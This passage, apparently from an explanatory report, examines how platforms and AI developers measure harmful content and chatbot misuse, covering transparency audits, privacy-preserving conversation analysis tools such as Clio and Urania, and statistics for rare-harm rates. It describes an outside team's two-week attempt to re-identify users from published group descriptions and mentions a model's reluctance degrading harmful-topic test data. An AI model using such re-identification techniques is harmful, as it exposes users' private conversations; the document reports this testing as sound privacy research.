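EY expressly gave no opinion on Meta's rules or on whether Meta identified and labelled violating content correctly. If reviewers missed half of the hateful posts in a sample, the prevalence figure would be about half what it should be, but both calculations would still agree and the controls could still work as designed. EY also cautioned that different but acceptable measurement techniques can give materially different results.

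The firm's opinion is therefore compatible with everything the BEEF respondents reported. The firm checked that Meta had calculated its figures correctly, while Béjar complained that Meta had chosen the wrong thing to measure. Barnett's review of YouTube's method was similarly limited, because he did not evaluate the reviewers' decisions either. To test the labels, an outsider would need to see a sample of the posts and judge them independently.

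### From voluntary reports to legal duties

Companies can also stop releasing data. Twitter reported on its enforcement twice a year, but after Elon Musk bought the company in October 2022 and renamed it X, it issued no full report until September 2024. In August 2024 Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool that journalists and researchers had used to see which public posts were spreading on Facebook and Instagram.

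The Digital Services Act, which made such reports compulsory in the EU, also requires platforms to send the reasons for their individual moderation decisions to a public database. At first each company laid out its reports differently, which made them hard to compare. Since July 2025 companies have had to collect their figures using a common template, and the first reports in that format were due in early 2026.

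The largest platforms must pay for an independent audit every year. These audits cover more than EY did, because they examine whether a platform meets its duties under the Act, including the duty to assess the risks its service creates. The platform must publish the audit report, though it may remove confidential parts. Since October 2025, researchers approved by a national regulator have also been able to request unpublished data to study those risks, which could allow them to compare a company's figures with the underlying records.

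The template mostly standardises counts of what platforms do, such as how many notices they receive, how many posts they restrict and how many complaints they uphold. It does not require an estimate of prevalence or a survey of users, so a platform can complete it without finding out how often people see harmful content or how many teenagers received unwanted sexual advances in the past week. Because each platform still writes its own rules, the numbers two companies enter in the same box can refer to different things.

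Meta's settlement with US states gives an independent auditor access to the company's staff, systems and raw data (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026, *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*). The auditor will check whether Meta makes the changes it agreed to for teenage users, and can take concerns directly to a committee of state attorneys general. If the auditor finds a serious weakness, Meta must draw up a plan to correct it. Jeff Allen, chief research officer of the nonprofit Integrity Institute, welcomed the outside check but noted that the states apparently have to keep the audit reports confidential, so parents are unlikely to see the data.

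## How can private conversations be turned into publishable totals?

Meta and YouTube employ people to look at the posts they count. For their usage studies, AI companies have instead had language models read the conversations, so that staff see only totals or short descriptions of groups. OpenAI's researchers chose a list of categories in advance and had a model sort messages into them. Anthropic built a tool that finds groups of similar conversations and describes each one. Google's researchers also group conversations, but they add random noise, which puts a mathematical limit on how much any single conversation can affect the results.

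### Why removing names is not enough

If a developer instead published its logs with names, addresses and phone numbers deleted, readers could still identify some people from other details. For example, a neighbour might recognise a woman from the combination of her rare illness, the subject she teaches and her brother's court case.

Language models can also pick up clues that a human reader would miss. In *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, Zaman and Garimella (2026) studied ChatGPT histories donated by 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. They removed every message that a model flagged as stating the user's age, gender, religion, ethnicity or role in the family. They then used Llama 3.3, an openly available model, to infer each person's country, gender and age bracket from the remaining messages. On a 0-to-1 accuracy scale, it scored 0.86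 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age. Most of the clues to country and gender appeared in the first 5% of a person's history.

The model relied heavily on stereotypes, such as inferring that users interested in technical subjects were male. It misclassified half of the women as men and did not correctly identify anyone aged 45 or over. Publishing such logs could therefore expose some users and lead readers to false conclusions about the rest. A user's country and gender are not enough to identify them, but they narrow the search for a reader who also has the details in the conversation.

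### Sorting messages into fixed categories

In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) randomly sampled about 1.1 million conversations from May 2024 to June 2025 and picked one message from each. The team included OpenAI staff and academic economists, and none of them read the messages.

First, a program called Privacy Filter removed personal information. A language model, GPT-5 mini, then received the message, up to ten earlier ones from the same conversation, and written definitions of the categories. The earlier messages were included because a message can be unclear without them. For example, "10 more" could be a request for more cultural activities to do with teenagers. The model returned a label, and the researchers saw only the labels.

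The main list had 24 categories, such as translation, cooking and computer programming, which the researchers combined into seven topics. By mid-2025, practical guidance made up about 29% of messages, while writing and seeking information each made up about 24%. Only 4.2% of messages over the whole period were about programming. A separate classifier labelled each message by whether it was for paid work. The share of messages not for paid work rose from 53% in June 2024 to 73% a year later.

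Relationships and personal reflection accounted for 1.9% of messages, and games and role play for 0.4%. Chatterji and colleagues call the share for companionship and emotional issues "fairly small". But people sent about 2.6 billion messages a day on ChatGPT's consumer plans in June 2025, so 1.9% would be about 50 million a day. The percentage does not show how many people sent them.

The researchers left out several groups of users and conversations:

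- customers on business and education plans;
- people who had opted out of letting OpenAI train models on their messages;
- people who gave their age as under 18;
- people who used ChatGPT without logging in;
- conversations that users had deleted;
- accounts that had been deactivated or banned.

Most of these exclusions are easy to defend on privacy grounds, but they make the study a poor guide to harm. It leaves out self-declared teenagers and the people OpenAI had already caught breaking its rules. Someone who deletes a conversation because it is embarrassing or incriminating is also missing from the figures.

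The 24 categories were not designed to find harm, and none is for dangerous or prohibited requests. A request for a fake text message from a bank would probably fall under "Personal Writing or Communication", along with letters to landlords. A developer can add a category for scams, but it has to think of that category before it can count them.

Because nobody read the ChatGPT messages, the researchers tested the classifiers on WildChat instead, a public collection of about a million chatbot conversations whose users agreed to share them. People labelled a sample, and the researchers report that the model's labels correlated highly with the human ones. This is good evidence that the model can apply the definitions, but ChatGPT's users may write about different things from WildChat's. Anthropic ran into this problem in 2026, when some questions that had worked well on WildChat produced misleading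 categories on conversations with Claude. WildChat has more casual and creative use than the Claude conversations. Such errors were hard to catch because nobody could read the Claude conversations.

Chatterji and colleagues also compared users by occupation, which could expose individuals, since a figure for an occupation with only one user would describe that person. To reduce this risk, an outside company held the job and education data for about 130,000 users in a system that ran only calculations both sides had approved. It released figures only for groups of at least 100 users. If there were 99 anaesthesiologists, the researchers would see them only as part of a larger group such as "medical professionals".

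Microsoft set a much lower minimum for a study of its workplace assistant, M365 Copilot. Every figure in *AI in the Enterprise* (Counts, Chen and colleagues, 2026) had to cover at least 5 users from 5 customer organisations, though most groups were far larger. Requiring several organisations keeps a published figure from describing the staff of a single company.

### Finding categories in the data

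Anthropic wanted to discover uses that nobody had thought to put on a list. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe the tool it built for this, which the company has since renamed Anthropic Insights. It works in six steps:

1. Claude answers a set of questions about each conversation, such as what task the user wants done. Its instructions are to leave out private information.
2. Another model converts each answer into a long list of numbers, so that answers with similar meanings get similar numbers. The program can then treat every conversation as a point in space and measure how close any two of them are.
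3. A standard method called k-means sorts the points into groups. It places a chosen number of centres among the points, assigns each point to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average position of its points, and repeats this until the groups settle. There may be thousands of groups.
4. The program discards any group with too few conversations or too few separate accounts.
5. Claude reads a sample of the answers in each remaining group and writes a title and a short description, again without private information. A further check by a model removes any group whose description still contains some.
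6. Claude arranges the groups under broader headings, so that an analyst can start with a few dozen subjects and work down to the details.

In one example from WildChat, a user wanted a caption for a video on why local small businesses should use video marketing. Clio grouped this request under social media captions, then under the broader category of social media content, and finally under digital marketing. At each broader level, the user is harder to identify, but the reader learns less about what the user wanted.

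Tamkin and colleagues ran Clio on a million conversations from Claude's Free and Pro plans in October 2024. The largest category, web and mobile app development, made up over 10% of them. Anthropic's *Clio* (2024) reports that the smaller groups included dream interpretation, crossword hints and counting the r's in "strawberry", a use few people would have thought to list in advance.

Tamkin and colleagues estimated that running the tool on 100,000 conversations would cost $48.81 at 2024 prices, or about $490 for a million. Narayanan and Kapoor had assumed in 2023 that analysing every conversation would cost too much. At these prices, the cost of sorting conversations is no longer a good reason for a large developer to publish nothing.

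To test Clio's accuracy, the team had Claude write 19,476 artificial conversations on 20 known topics in 15 languages. Clio assigned 94% of them to the right topic, compared with 5% for random guessing. Accuracy was at least 92% in every language. On a second set of 19,488 conversations about harmful subjects, such as making illegal drugs, accuracy fell to 84%. The researchers attribute the drop partly to Claude's reluctance to deal with such material, which also made the test conversations worse, and partly to overlap between categories such as conspiracy theories and pseudoscientific health advice.

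Staff also checked Clio's output on real conversations. Of 200 summaries, 96% were accurate. Most errors occurred when the user raised several subjects in a long conversation and the summary left some out. On average, about 3% of the conversations in a group did not clearly belong there.

These are good results for sorting conversations by subject, but the artificial conversations were probably tidier than real ones because Claude wrote each to fit a topic. The tests did not cover questions about how Claude behaved or how users felt, so the 94% is not evidence that Clio can tell whether a user is in distress. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns readers not to cite the accuracy figures for such questions.

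The appendix gives other reasons to treat findings of harm with caution. If asked what Claude did wrong in each conversation, Claude will name a fault every time, however trivial. The instructions for writing group descriptions also encourage clear statements of harmful behaviour. As a result, ordinary legal guidance may be labelled "uncredentialed legal advice", and a group's title may describe its worst conversations better than its typical ones.

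The sizes of the groups are unreliable too. Two runs on the same data will group it differently, and one subject may be split between several groups because Claude worded its answers differently. About 10% of conversations on Claude.ai cover more than one subject, but each conversation goes into only one group. Anthropic therefore advises researchers to use fixed categories to measure how common something is, and to use the groups to see what each category contains. If 2% of conversations fell into a group about self-harm, for example, that figure would be a weak basis for estimating how common such conversations are.

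### Do the group descriptions leak?

A description of a thousand conversations can still reveal private details from one of them. Tamkin and colleagues checked for this by having a model rate 5,000 conversations at each stage. About 10% of the original conversations contained information that could identify a person, a small group or a specific organisation. After the first summaries the figure was about 1.5%, and none of the final group descriptions contained such information. The rating model had judged 98% of 1,237 test examples correctly, so it could have missed an occasional leak.

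In *CanaryBench*, Mehta (2026) tested a cruder system than Clio. He generated 3,000 artificial conversations and planted unique strings, such as invented email addresses, in many of them. He then grouped the conversations and produced summaries that quoted examples from each group. Planted strings appeared in the summaries of 50 of the 52 groups that contained any.

That result follows almost directly from the design, though it sounds alarming. Most of the conversations contained a planted string, and the summaries copied text from them. Only 51 of the 1,835 planted strings (about 3%) leaked, because each summary quoted so little. The low average doesn't protect people whose details are in the quoted examples.

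Mehta then applied two safeguards. He published only groups of at least 25 conversations, and he ran a filter that removed email addresses, phone numbers and similar patterns. None of the planted strings leaked this time, but the number of published groups fell from 54 to 32. He did not test the safeguards separately, so it is unclear whether losing those 22 groups did much to protect privacy. Mehta had also written the filter to catch strings like the ones he planted, an advantage it would not have in real use. He acknowledges that it would miss a description such as "the developer from Palo Alto" who announced a startup on a certain date. A group of 25 conversations by one person would also meet his minimum.

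The strongest public test so far used real conversations. In 2026 Anthropic let three outside research teams use Anthropic Insights to study about 250,000 Claude conversations each. Before publishing the results, Anthropic gave the group descriptions to researchers at Imperial College London's AI Security and Privacy Lab, who had two weeks to try to identify users.

They worked from a threat model, a document that sets out what an attacker might want and be able to do. Anthropic's lists four kinds of harm:

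- linking a named person to something they discussed with Claude, such as their bankruptcy;
- learning a sensitive fact about an identifiable person, such as a serious illness;
- learning something sensitive about a small group, such as one local congregation;
- linking an organisation to a secret, such as an unannounced product.

The attacker in the threat model is a competent outsider who has everything Anthropic published, understands how the tool works, can search the web, social media and public records, and has access to the most capable AI models. Anthropic gave the Imperial team $1,000 of credit to use Claude. The threat model does not cover people who break into Anthropic's systems or employees who misuse the original conversations.

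The Imperial researchers could not identify any user and found no violation of the threat model. However, they linked one group to a popular open-source software project with high confidence, because the group's description contained distinctive phrases from the software. Anthropic does not count this as a breach of privacy, since many unrelated people use the project. But the link shows that unusual wording can survive both of Claude's rewrites, and a private detail could leak the same way. Anthropic plans to change how it generates descriptions, run the same attack on future releases, and substantially raise the minimum number of users in a group.

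This audit is better evidence than a test on artificial data, but it covers one release and two weeks of effort. Anthropic staff had also read every description before handing the data over, so the audit tested the tool and the manual review together. A future attacker will have better models and more time, and Anthropic cannot take back data it has published.

### Adding noise

Clio's safeguards depend on Claude following its instructions, and nobody can prove that it always will. Differential privacy offers a guarantee that doesn't depend on a model's behaviour. It limits how much any one person's data, or any one conversation in the versions Google has used, can affect the published result.

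Suppose a developer reports how many conversations in its data were about bankruptcy. The true number is 40, and one of those conversations is Ana's. Someone who already knows about the other 39 could tell from the exact figure that Ana had asked about bankruptcy too. To prevent this, the developer adds a random whole number, which can be positive, negative or zero and is most likely to be close to zero. With one standard form of this noise, the developer will publish 40 about 46% of the time if Ana's conversation is in the data, and about 17% of the time if it is not. Someone who knows about the other 39 and sees "40" has some reason to suspect Ana but cannot be sure.

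The formal definition compares two sets of data that differ by one conversation. For every possible set of results E, it requires that

Pr[result in E, with the conversation] ≤ e^ε × Pr[result in E, without it] + δ

and the same must hold with the two sides swapped. The number e is about 2.72, and δ is a small allowance for exceptions. The number ε (epsilon), also known as the privacy budget, sets the strength of the protection, and a smaller ε protects people better. In the example, 46% is about 2.7 times 17%, so ε is 1 and δ is 0. If the developer chose an ε of 0.1, the two chances would be 5.0% and 4.5%, and the published figure would reveal almost nothing about Ana. It would also be wrong by about 10 on average. An error of 10 makes no difference to a count of 100,000, but it makes a count of 12 nearly useless.

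*URANIA* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to chatbot conversations. The system, also called Urania, begins like Clio, by summarising conversations and turning the summaries into points. It adds noise when it places the centres of the groups and again when it counts the conversations in each group, and it skips groups whose noisy count is too low. For each conversation in a sample, a model then picks up to five keywords from a list of about 200. Urania adds noise to the keyword counts, keeps the most common keywords, and has a model write the group's description from these alone, so the model cannot copy a name out of a conversation.

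The researchers ran Urania on a public set of chatbot conversations and compared it with a simplified copy of Clio that lacked this guarantee. The table shows the share of topics in the copy's summaries that Urania's summaries also covered. Urania uses part of its budget at each of four stages, including building the keyword list, and the total is the sum of these four amounts.

| Setting, as Liu and colleagues name it | Total ε | Largest factor by which one conversation can change the chance of a result (e^ε) | Share of topics covered | Number of groups |
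|---|---|---|---|---|
| No privacy | No limit | No limit | 91% | Not given |
| Very low privacy | 17 | About 24 million | 72% | About 3,700 |
| Low privacy | 14 | About 1.2 million | 46% | About 3,300 |
| Medium privacy | 8 | About 3,000 | 27% | Not given |
| High privacy | 5 | About 150 | 8% | About 300 |

At the strictest privacy setting, more than nine in ten topics disappeared. Even there the formal privacy guarantee is weak, since including one conversation could make a given result up to 150 times as likely. Moving from the lowest setting to the next removed only 11% of the groups but 36% of the topic coverage. Liu and colleagues suspect that the noisy grouping may systematically drop certain kinds of conversation, but they could not tell which. If it drops unusual subjects first, rare harms would be among the topics lost.

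A language model that compared the two sets of summaries preferred Urania's 62–70% of the time, but both sets averaged below 1.4 out of 5 when a model scored the summaries separately.

Google's study *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) used Urania to analyse 2.1 million conversations in which people had made or edited images with Gemini. The total ε for all the statistics was at most 0.04, so one conversation could change the chance of any result by at most about 4%. Random sampling helps keep ε this low, because any given conversation was probably not in the sample. With millions of conversations, the researchers could still describe about 800 groups, from restaurant menus to portraits in the style of oil paintings. But they say that, because of the noise, they could not precisely compare how people worded their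 requests for different purposes.

The study shows that a company can publish usage figures with a strong privacy guarantee, but it contains little about harm. The researchers kept five kinds of use, including marketing, education and viral trends, and removed conversations that fitted none of them. They also dropped groups of fewer than 50 conversations. The study does not show how often people asked Gemini for fake sexual images of someone they knew, one of the harms Narayanan and Kapoor wanted companies to count.

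Urania's guarantee protects each conversation separately, but many people have hundreds. With an ε of 0.04, one person's 50 conversations could together make a result up to e² (about seven) times as likely as it would be without them. Liu and colleagues describe protecting all of a person's conversations at once as an open problem.

### What a minimum group size hides

All of these companies withhold figures about small groups. Suppose a developer analyses all of one week's conversations and publishes figures only for groups of at least 100 users. In that week, 60 people ask how to hide a tracking device in a former partner's car. The software finds this group but deletes it, so a reader of the report cannot tell whether anyone asked.

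In the same week, 60 members of a small religious community ask how to leave it without losing their families. The software also deletes this group, rightly, because other members might guess who had been asking. If the developer lowers the minimum to 50, it publishes both groups. The rule depends only on a group's size, which has little to do with how dangerous its members are or how much protection they need.

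A larger sample solves part of the problem. If the developer had analysed only one conversation in ten, a pattern involving 600 people would have shrunk to about 60 in the sample, too few to report. Analysing every conversation would make that pattern reportable, but not one that involves only 60 people in total. Some of the worst misuse involves very few people, and a dozen people seeking help with a biological weapon would matter more than thousands of students cheating on essays.

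The developer could also combine the tracker requests with other attempts to spy on a partner. If 900 people made such requests, it could safely publish that total. Readers would learn that the problem exists but not that it involves tracking devices. This works best with fixed categories, because the developer can define a broad category for covert surveillance in advance. When software forms the groups, it might instead put the tracker requests in a group about car electronics. Anthropic says it merges groups that are too small to publish, so some of its published groups combine unrelated activities.

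With fixed categories, a developer can also print "fewer than 100" instead of leaving a category out, which tells readers that it checked. But it has to make sure that readers can't calculate the exact number from the other figures in the table. In an example from Anthropic's threat model, 70% of a group of 100 conversations show low frustration and 29% show medium. The company has withheld the figure for high frustration, but anyone can work out that it is one conversation. Anthropic treats this as a breach only if it leads to one of the four harms on its list.

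The developer does not have to accept these limits. When Anthropic uses Clio to enforce its rules, it switches off the minimum group sizes and the final privacy check, and a small number of authorised staff can trace a group back to individual accounts. Anthropic found a network of automated accounts producing search-engine spam this way, although none of the conversations broke a rule when read alone. Tamkin and colleagues caution that, even without a minimum, Clio is not useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse, because it detects patterns across many conversations. The higher minimums that Anthropic plans after the Imperial audit will make its users harder to identify, but will also remove more patterns like the tracker requests from the data outsiders can study.

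## How is the rate of a rare harm estimated?

A developer can estimate how common scam requests are by picking conversations at random, having a person or a language model label each one, and dividing the number labeled as scam requests by the number sampled. The estimate can be wrong because the sample happens to contain too many or too few scam requests, or because some labels are wrong. A larger sample reduces the error due to chance but does not make the labels more accurate.

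### How large a sample has to be

Suppose that 0.1% of conversations are scam requests, and that the developer labels 10,000 random conversations without mistakes. It should find about 10 scam requests, but could easily find 6 or 15. If it finds exactly 10, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.05% to 0.18%. On a service with 100 million conversations, that is 50,000 to 180,000 scam requests.

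The width of the confidence interval, relative to the rate, depends mostly on how many cases the sample contains. To get within 10% of the true rate, a developer needs about 380 cases. That means labeling about 380,000 conversations if the rate is 1 in 1,000, and 38 million if it is 1 in 100,000.

If a sample of n conversations contains no cases of a harm, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, a rule statisticians call the "rule of three". For 10,000 conversations the limit is 0.03%, or 30,000 scam requests among 100 million conversations. OpenAI's researchers faced this limit when they used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations to measure and predict how often the company's models misbehave. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* that a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations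 will probably not appear in a sample of one million. The chance of seeing it even once is about 10%.

These calculations also assume that each case is independent. If one person pastes the same scam request into 50 conversations, a sample may include several of them even though they all come from one scammer. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026), a study of people who abuse chatbots, found that 37.4% of the messages its software flagged were repeats. The study acknowledges that its published intervals are too narrow because they treat every message as independent. A developer can avoid this by sampling users instead of messages, or by treating all of one user's messages as a single group when calculating the interval.

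### Sampling likely cases more heavily

Meta and YouTube find more violations for the same amount of work by taking more of their sample from places where they expect violations. The image-sharing site Pinterest does this every day, and its staff published the formulas. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, start by giving each image or video that people saw that day a weight:

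w = C^ν × (s^γ + ε)

C is the number of times people viewed the item that day, and s is a risk score from the models Pinterest uses to enforce its rules. ν and γ control how much the views and the risk score matter. The small number ε ensures that items with very low scores can still be selected. An item's chance of selection on each draw, p, is its weight divided by the total weight of all items. New items often have no risk score yet, so Pinterest can give them the day's middle score to keep them eligible.

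A language model then labels the selected items, and Pinterest calculates

estimated prevalence = Σ(C × Y / p) ÷ Σ(C / p)

Σ means that Pinterest adds up the values for all the items in the sample. Y is 1 if the item breaks the rule and 0 if it does not. Dividing by p, which is called inverse-probability weighting, cancels out the uneven sampling, because an item that was ten times as likely to be selected counts for a tenth as much. As in YouTube's method, a poor scoring model makes the interval wider but does not push the estimate up or down.

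A chatbot developer could use the same formula with C set to 1 for every conversation. Suppose it has a million conversations, of which 1,000 are scam requests, and a rough classifier flags 10,000 as suspicious. The developer labels 5,000 of the flagged conversations and 5,000 of the rest.

| Group | Conversations | Scam requests | Labelled | Scam requests found | Conversations each label represents | Estimated scam requests |
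|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious | 10,000 | 800 | 5,000 | 400 | 2 | 800 |
| All others | 990,000 | 200 | 5,000 | 1 | 198 | 198 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 401 | | 998 |

Scam requests make up 4% of the labelled conversations, but weighting gives the correct estimate of 0.1%. The developer has also found 401 scam requests, compared with the 10 expected in a random sample of the same size.

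This reduces the uncertainty by only about a third, although it sounds like a fortyfold improvement, because the single scam request found in the unsuspicious group counts as 198. If the developer had found none there, its estimate would have been 0.08%, and if it had found three, 0.14%. The extra cases from the suspicious group provide little information about how many scam requests the rough classifier missed.

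Pinterest's own gains were smaller than in this invented example. Dobi and colleagues compared their method with sampling by views alone over a year of daily runs. For the same number of labels, their method's samples had 6.0, 11.4 and 10.8 times the share of violating items in three policy areas. They report that the method therefore needs fewer labels for an interval of a given width, but warn that a few heavily weighted items can dominate a day's estimate when violations are very rare.

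Pinterest collects 10,000 to 100,000 labels a day, depending on the policy area, which typically lets it detect a change of 5–6.5% in the usual rate from one week to another. It can afford this many because a language model costs about 95% less per thousand labels than human reviewers. However, the company keeps its prevalence figures confidential and does not name the three policy areas, so outsiders can check how it measures violations but not how many people see them.

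### What happens when the classifier makes mistakes

If a classifier labels everyone's conversations, there is no sampling error, and the classifier's mistakes become the main problem. Suppose a developer has 100 million users, and 100,000 of them (0.1%) ask for help with a scam. The classifier has 90% recall, meaning it flags 90% of these users. Its false positive rate is 0.1%, so it also flags one in a thousand of the other users.

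| | Asked for help with a scam | Did not ask | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90,000 | 99,900 | 189,900 |
| Not flagged | 10,000 | 99,800,100 | 99,810,100 |
| Total | 100,000 | 99,900,000 | 100,000,000 |

The classifier labels 99.9% of users correctly, yet it gives a measured rate of 0.19%, almost twice the true rate. Its precision, the share of flagged users who asked for help with a scam, is only about 47%. Innocent users outnumber the others by 999 to 1, so even a tiny error rate among them produces more flags than the true cases do.

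Precision depends on how common the behaviour is. If 10% of users asked for help with scams, the same classifier would flag 9 million of them and only 90,000 innocent users, giving a precision of 99%. A developer that tests its classifier on a set of conversations in which half are scam requests will therefore measure a far higher precision than the classifier would have on real traffic.

A measured rate can also be accurate only because the classifier's errors cancel out. With a false positive rate of 0.01%, the classifier would flag 9,990 innocent users and miss 10,000 real cases. The developer's published total would be almost correct, but about one in ten of the users it counted would be innocent.

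### Correcting the measured rate

If the developer knows its classifier's error rates, it can work backwards from the measured rate to the true one. The standard method is the Rogan-Gladen estimator, which epidemiologists have used since 1978 to correct the results of imperfect medical tests. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, derive it from a simple observation. The people whom a test flags are either true cases that it caught or other people whom it flagged by mistake:

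measured rate = recall × true rate + false positive rate × (1 − true rate)

Solving this for the true rate gives

true rate = (measured rate − false positive rate) ÷ (recall − false positive rate)

In the scam example, this is (0.1899% − 0.1%) ÷ (90% − 0.1%), or 0.1%, the correct rate. But the developer has to estimate the error rates, and small mistakes in those estimates can change the answer a lot. The table applies the formula to the same 189,900 flagged users under different assumptions.

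| Assumed false positive rate | Assumed recall | Corrected rate | Users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 90% | 0.16% | About 156,000 |
| 0.10% | 90% | 0.10% | 100,000 |
| 0.10% | 80% | 0.11% | About 113,000 |
| 0.15% | 90% | 0.04% | About 44,000 |
| 0.20% | 90% | −0.01% | Impossible |

Changing the assumed recall from 90% to 80% makes little difference to the estimate. Raising the assumed false positive rate from 0.10% to 0.15% cuts it by more than half, to about 0.04%, and at 0.20% the estimate is negative. A negative estimate means the assumed error rates don't fit the data. *Sensitivity and specificity in prevalence studies* (Izbicki, Diniz and Bastos, 2020) notes that the estimator often produces negative estimates.

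To tell a false positive rate of 0.10% from one of 0.15%, the developer has to run the classifier on conversations that people have already judged innocent. At a rate of 0.10%, 10,000 such conversations would produce about 10 false positives, with a 95% interval of about 0.05% to 0.18%. The harm rate, corrected for false positives, could then be anywhere from almost zero to 0.16%. False positives are as rare as the harm itself, so measuring them takes as large a sample.

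The same problem caused a public dispute early in the Covid-19 pandemic. Researchers tested 3,330 people in Santa Clara County, California, for antibodies to the virus, and 50 of them (1.5%) tested positive. The test had also given 2 positive results on 401 samples known to contain no antibodies, a false positive rate of about 0.5%. But 2 errors are too few to measure a rate precisely. *Estimation of Covid-19 Prevalence from Serology Tests* (Toulis, 2020) showed that the actual false positive rate could plausibly have been 1.5%, in which case all 50 positive results could have been mistakes. The California data were compatible with any prevalence from 0% to 2%. If the false positive rate was close to 0.5%, the range narrowed to 0.7–1.5%.

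Edwards and colleagues give a smaller example from a survey in East Africa, where a rapid HIV test was positive for 12 of 225 pregnant participants, or 5.3%. Correcting for test errors lowered the estimate to 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, which is larger than the estimate itself. The false positive rate used in the correction came from a separate study of only 32 HIV-negative people, one of whom tested positive.

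The error rates must also be the same for the people in the validation study and the people in the main one. This is a particular concern for chatbots, because researchers who cannot read private conversations may have to test their classifiers on public ones, as Chatterji and colleagues did in their study of ChatGPT. Suppose the true rate of harm is 0.10%, and the false positive rate is 0.10% on public conversations but 0.15% on private ones. The developer would measure a rate of 0.24% and correct it to 0.16%, which is still too high.

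*Counting the Uncounted* (2026), a study that searched police reports of car crashes for mentions of pregnancy and fetal harm, dealt with a similar rate of about one in a thousand. It explains that at this rate, the corrected count is meaningless unless the false positive rate is close to zero. The study therefore applied the correction only to a narrower set of reports, in which true cases were about a thousand times more common. This makes the count within the set far more reliable, but cases outside it go uncounted unless someone also checks a sample of the remaining reports.

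### Checking what the classifier missed

A developer can use the same idea without the Rogan-Gladen formula by having people review some of the users the classifier flagged and some of those it didn't. In the scam example, suppose reviewers look at 1,000 of the 189,900 flagged users and confirm that 474 asked for help with a scam. The developer can then estimate that between 84,000 and 96,000 of all the flagged users did.

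The rate among unflagged users is much harder to estimate, because the 10,000 missed cases are spread among almost 100 million people, about one in ten thousand. If reviewers look at 1,000 unflagged users, they will probably find no missed cases, and by the rule of three there could still be up to about 300,000. Reviewing 100,000 unflagged users would narrow the range to between about 5,000 and 18,000, but reviewers would have to read the conversations of all of them, and nearly all had done nothing wrong.

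Developers and researchers are therefore tempted to check only what the classifier flagged, which gives a good estimate of precision but no information about recall. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* relied mainly on such checks. Human reviewers also looked at 29 messages that the classifier had not flagged and found 4 missed cases (13.8%, with an interval from 5.5% to 30.6%). The sample was too small to give a precise figure, but it was enough to show that the classifier was missing a lot.

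*Beyond Simulations* (2026), a study of the mental health chatbot Ash, used a language model to label 20,000 conversations for signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Clinicians also reviewed 600 conversations chosen at random, whether or not the model had flagged them. The study used the rule of three to set an upper limit on missed cases, which is 0.5% for 600 conversations. That limit is informative for a mental health service, where many users may be in distress. But if a behaviour was found in only 0.1% of conversations, the model could still have missed most cases.

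Prediction-powered inference is one statistical method for getting more out of a small number of human labels. People label a random sample that the model has also labelled. The developer calculates how much the model's rate exceeds the human rate in that sample, then subtracts the difference from the model's rate on all the data. This method doesn't require estimates of recall or the false positive rate. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proved that it gives more precise results than the Rogan-Gladen estimator when samples are large.

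For rare harms, however, even this method needs many labels. In the scam example, if people labelled 10,000 users, the basic version would leave slightly more uncertainty than using the human labels alone. A refined version, which relies less on the classifier when it is often wrong, would reduce the uncertainty by about a quarter.

### Errors that a larger sample does not cure

All these methods assume that the human labels are correct. Pinterest's *Calibrate Globally, Measure Everywhere* (2026), a companion to the work by Dobi and colleagues, describes its estimates as unbiased for each category "as defined by the labeling rubric". If the written definition is vague or labelers apply it badly, a developer can label every conversation it has and still get the wrong rate.

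When a category of harm is vague, its estimated rate depends on how it is defined. Many people would call a message that impersonates a bank a scam, but they may disagree about a sales email with an invented deadline. If 0.05% of conversations involve clear scams and another 0.10% involve misleading sales emails, the scam rate is either 0.05% or 0.15%, depending on whether the sales emails count, and a report may not mention that decision. Measurements of rude and abusive language in *ShareChat* (2025), a public collection of chatbot conversations, varied in a similar way. The share with toxic messages from users was 6.8% or 9.7%, depending on the detection software, and the share with toxic answers from the chatbots was 3.0% or 5.8%.

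A developer can also leave out the category it needs. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied a language model that graded test conversations with a food-ordering chatbot. The model could give marks only for understanding the customer, personalisation and "brand voice". It wrote notes on 114 conversations in which the chatbot mishandled the basket or the confirmation of an order, and in 113 of them it marked the chatbot down for brand voice. A reader of the totals would have concluded that the chatbot's tone was the problem.

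Suppose two reviewers label the same 10,000 conversations. One finds 10 scam requests and the other finds 20, with 8 in common. They gave the same label to 99.86% of the conversations, but one reviewer's rate is double the other's. When a harm is rare, almost all of the agreement is about obviously harmless conversations, so a report should include the agreement rate among conversations that at least one reviewer flagged. In this example, that rate is 8 out of 22, or 36%.

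*Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest* (Tian, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) describes a reference set of content, labelled by experts, that Pinterest uses to check both its human reviewers and its language models. This helps keep labels consistent, although the experts still have to settle borderline cases. According to Dobi and colleagues, daily changes in many of Pinterest's figures come less from sampling error than from unclear cases, the interpretation of the rules and shifts in what people post. They found that labelling more items doesn't help when the problem is the quality of the decisions.

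Developers replace their models often, so the labelling model may change between reports, and the new one may apply the same definition differently. If the false positive rate in the scam example rose from 0.10% to 0.15%, the measured rate would rise from 0.19% to 0.24%. Scam requests would appear to have increased by about a quarter even though users hadn't changed. In *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations*, OpenAI similarly warned that small differences in measurement could have a significant effect on the low rates in its mental health figures.

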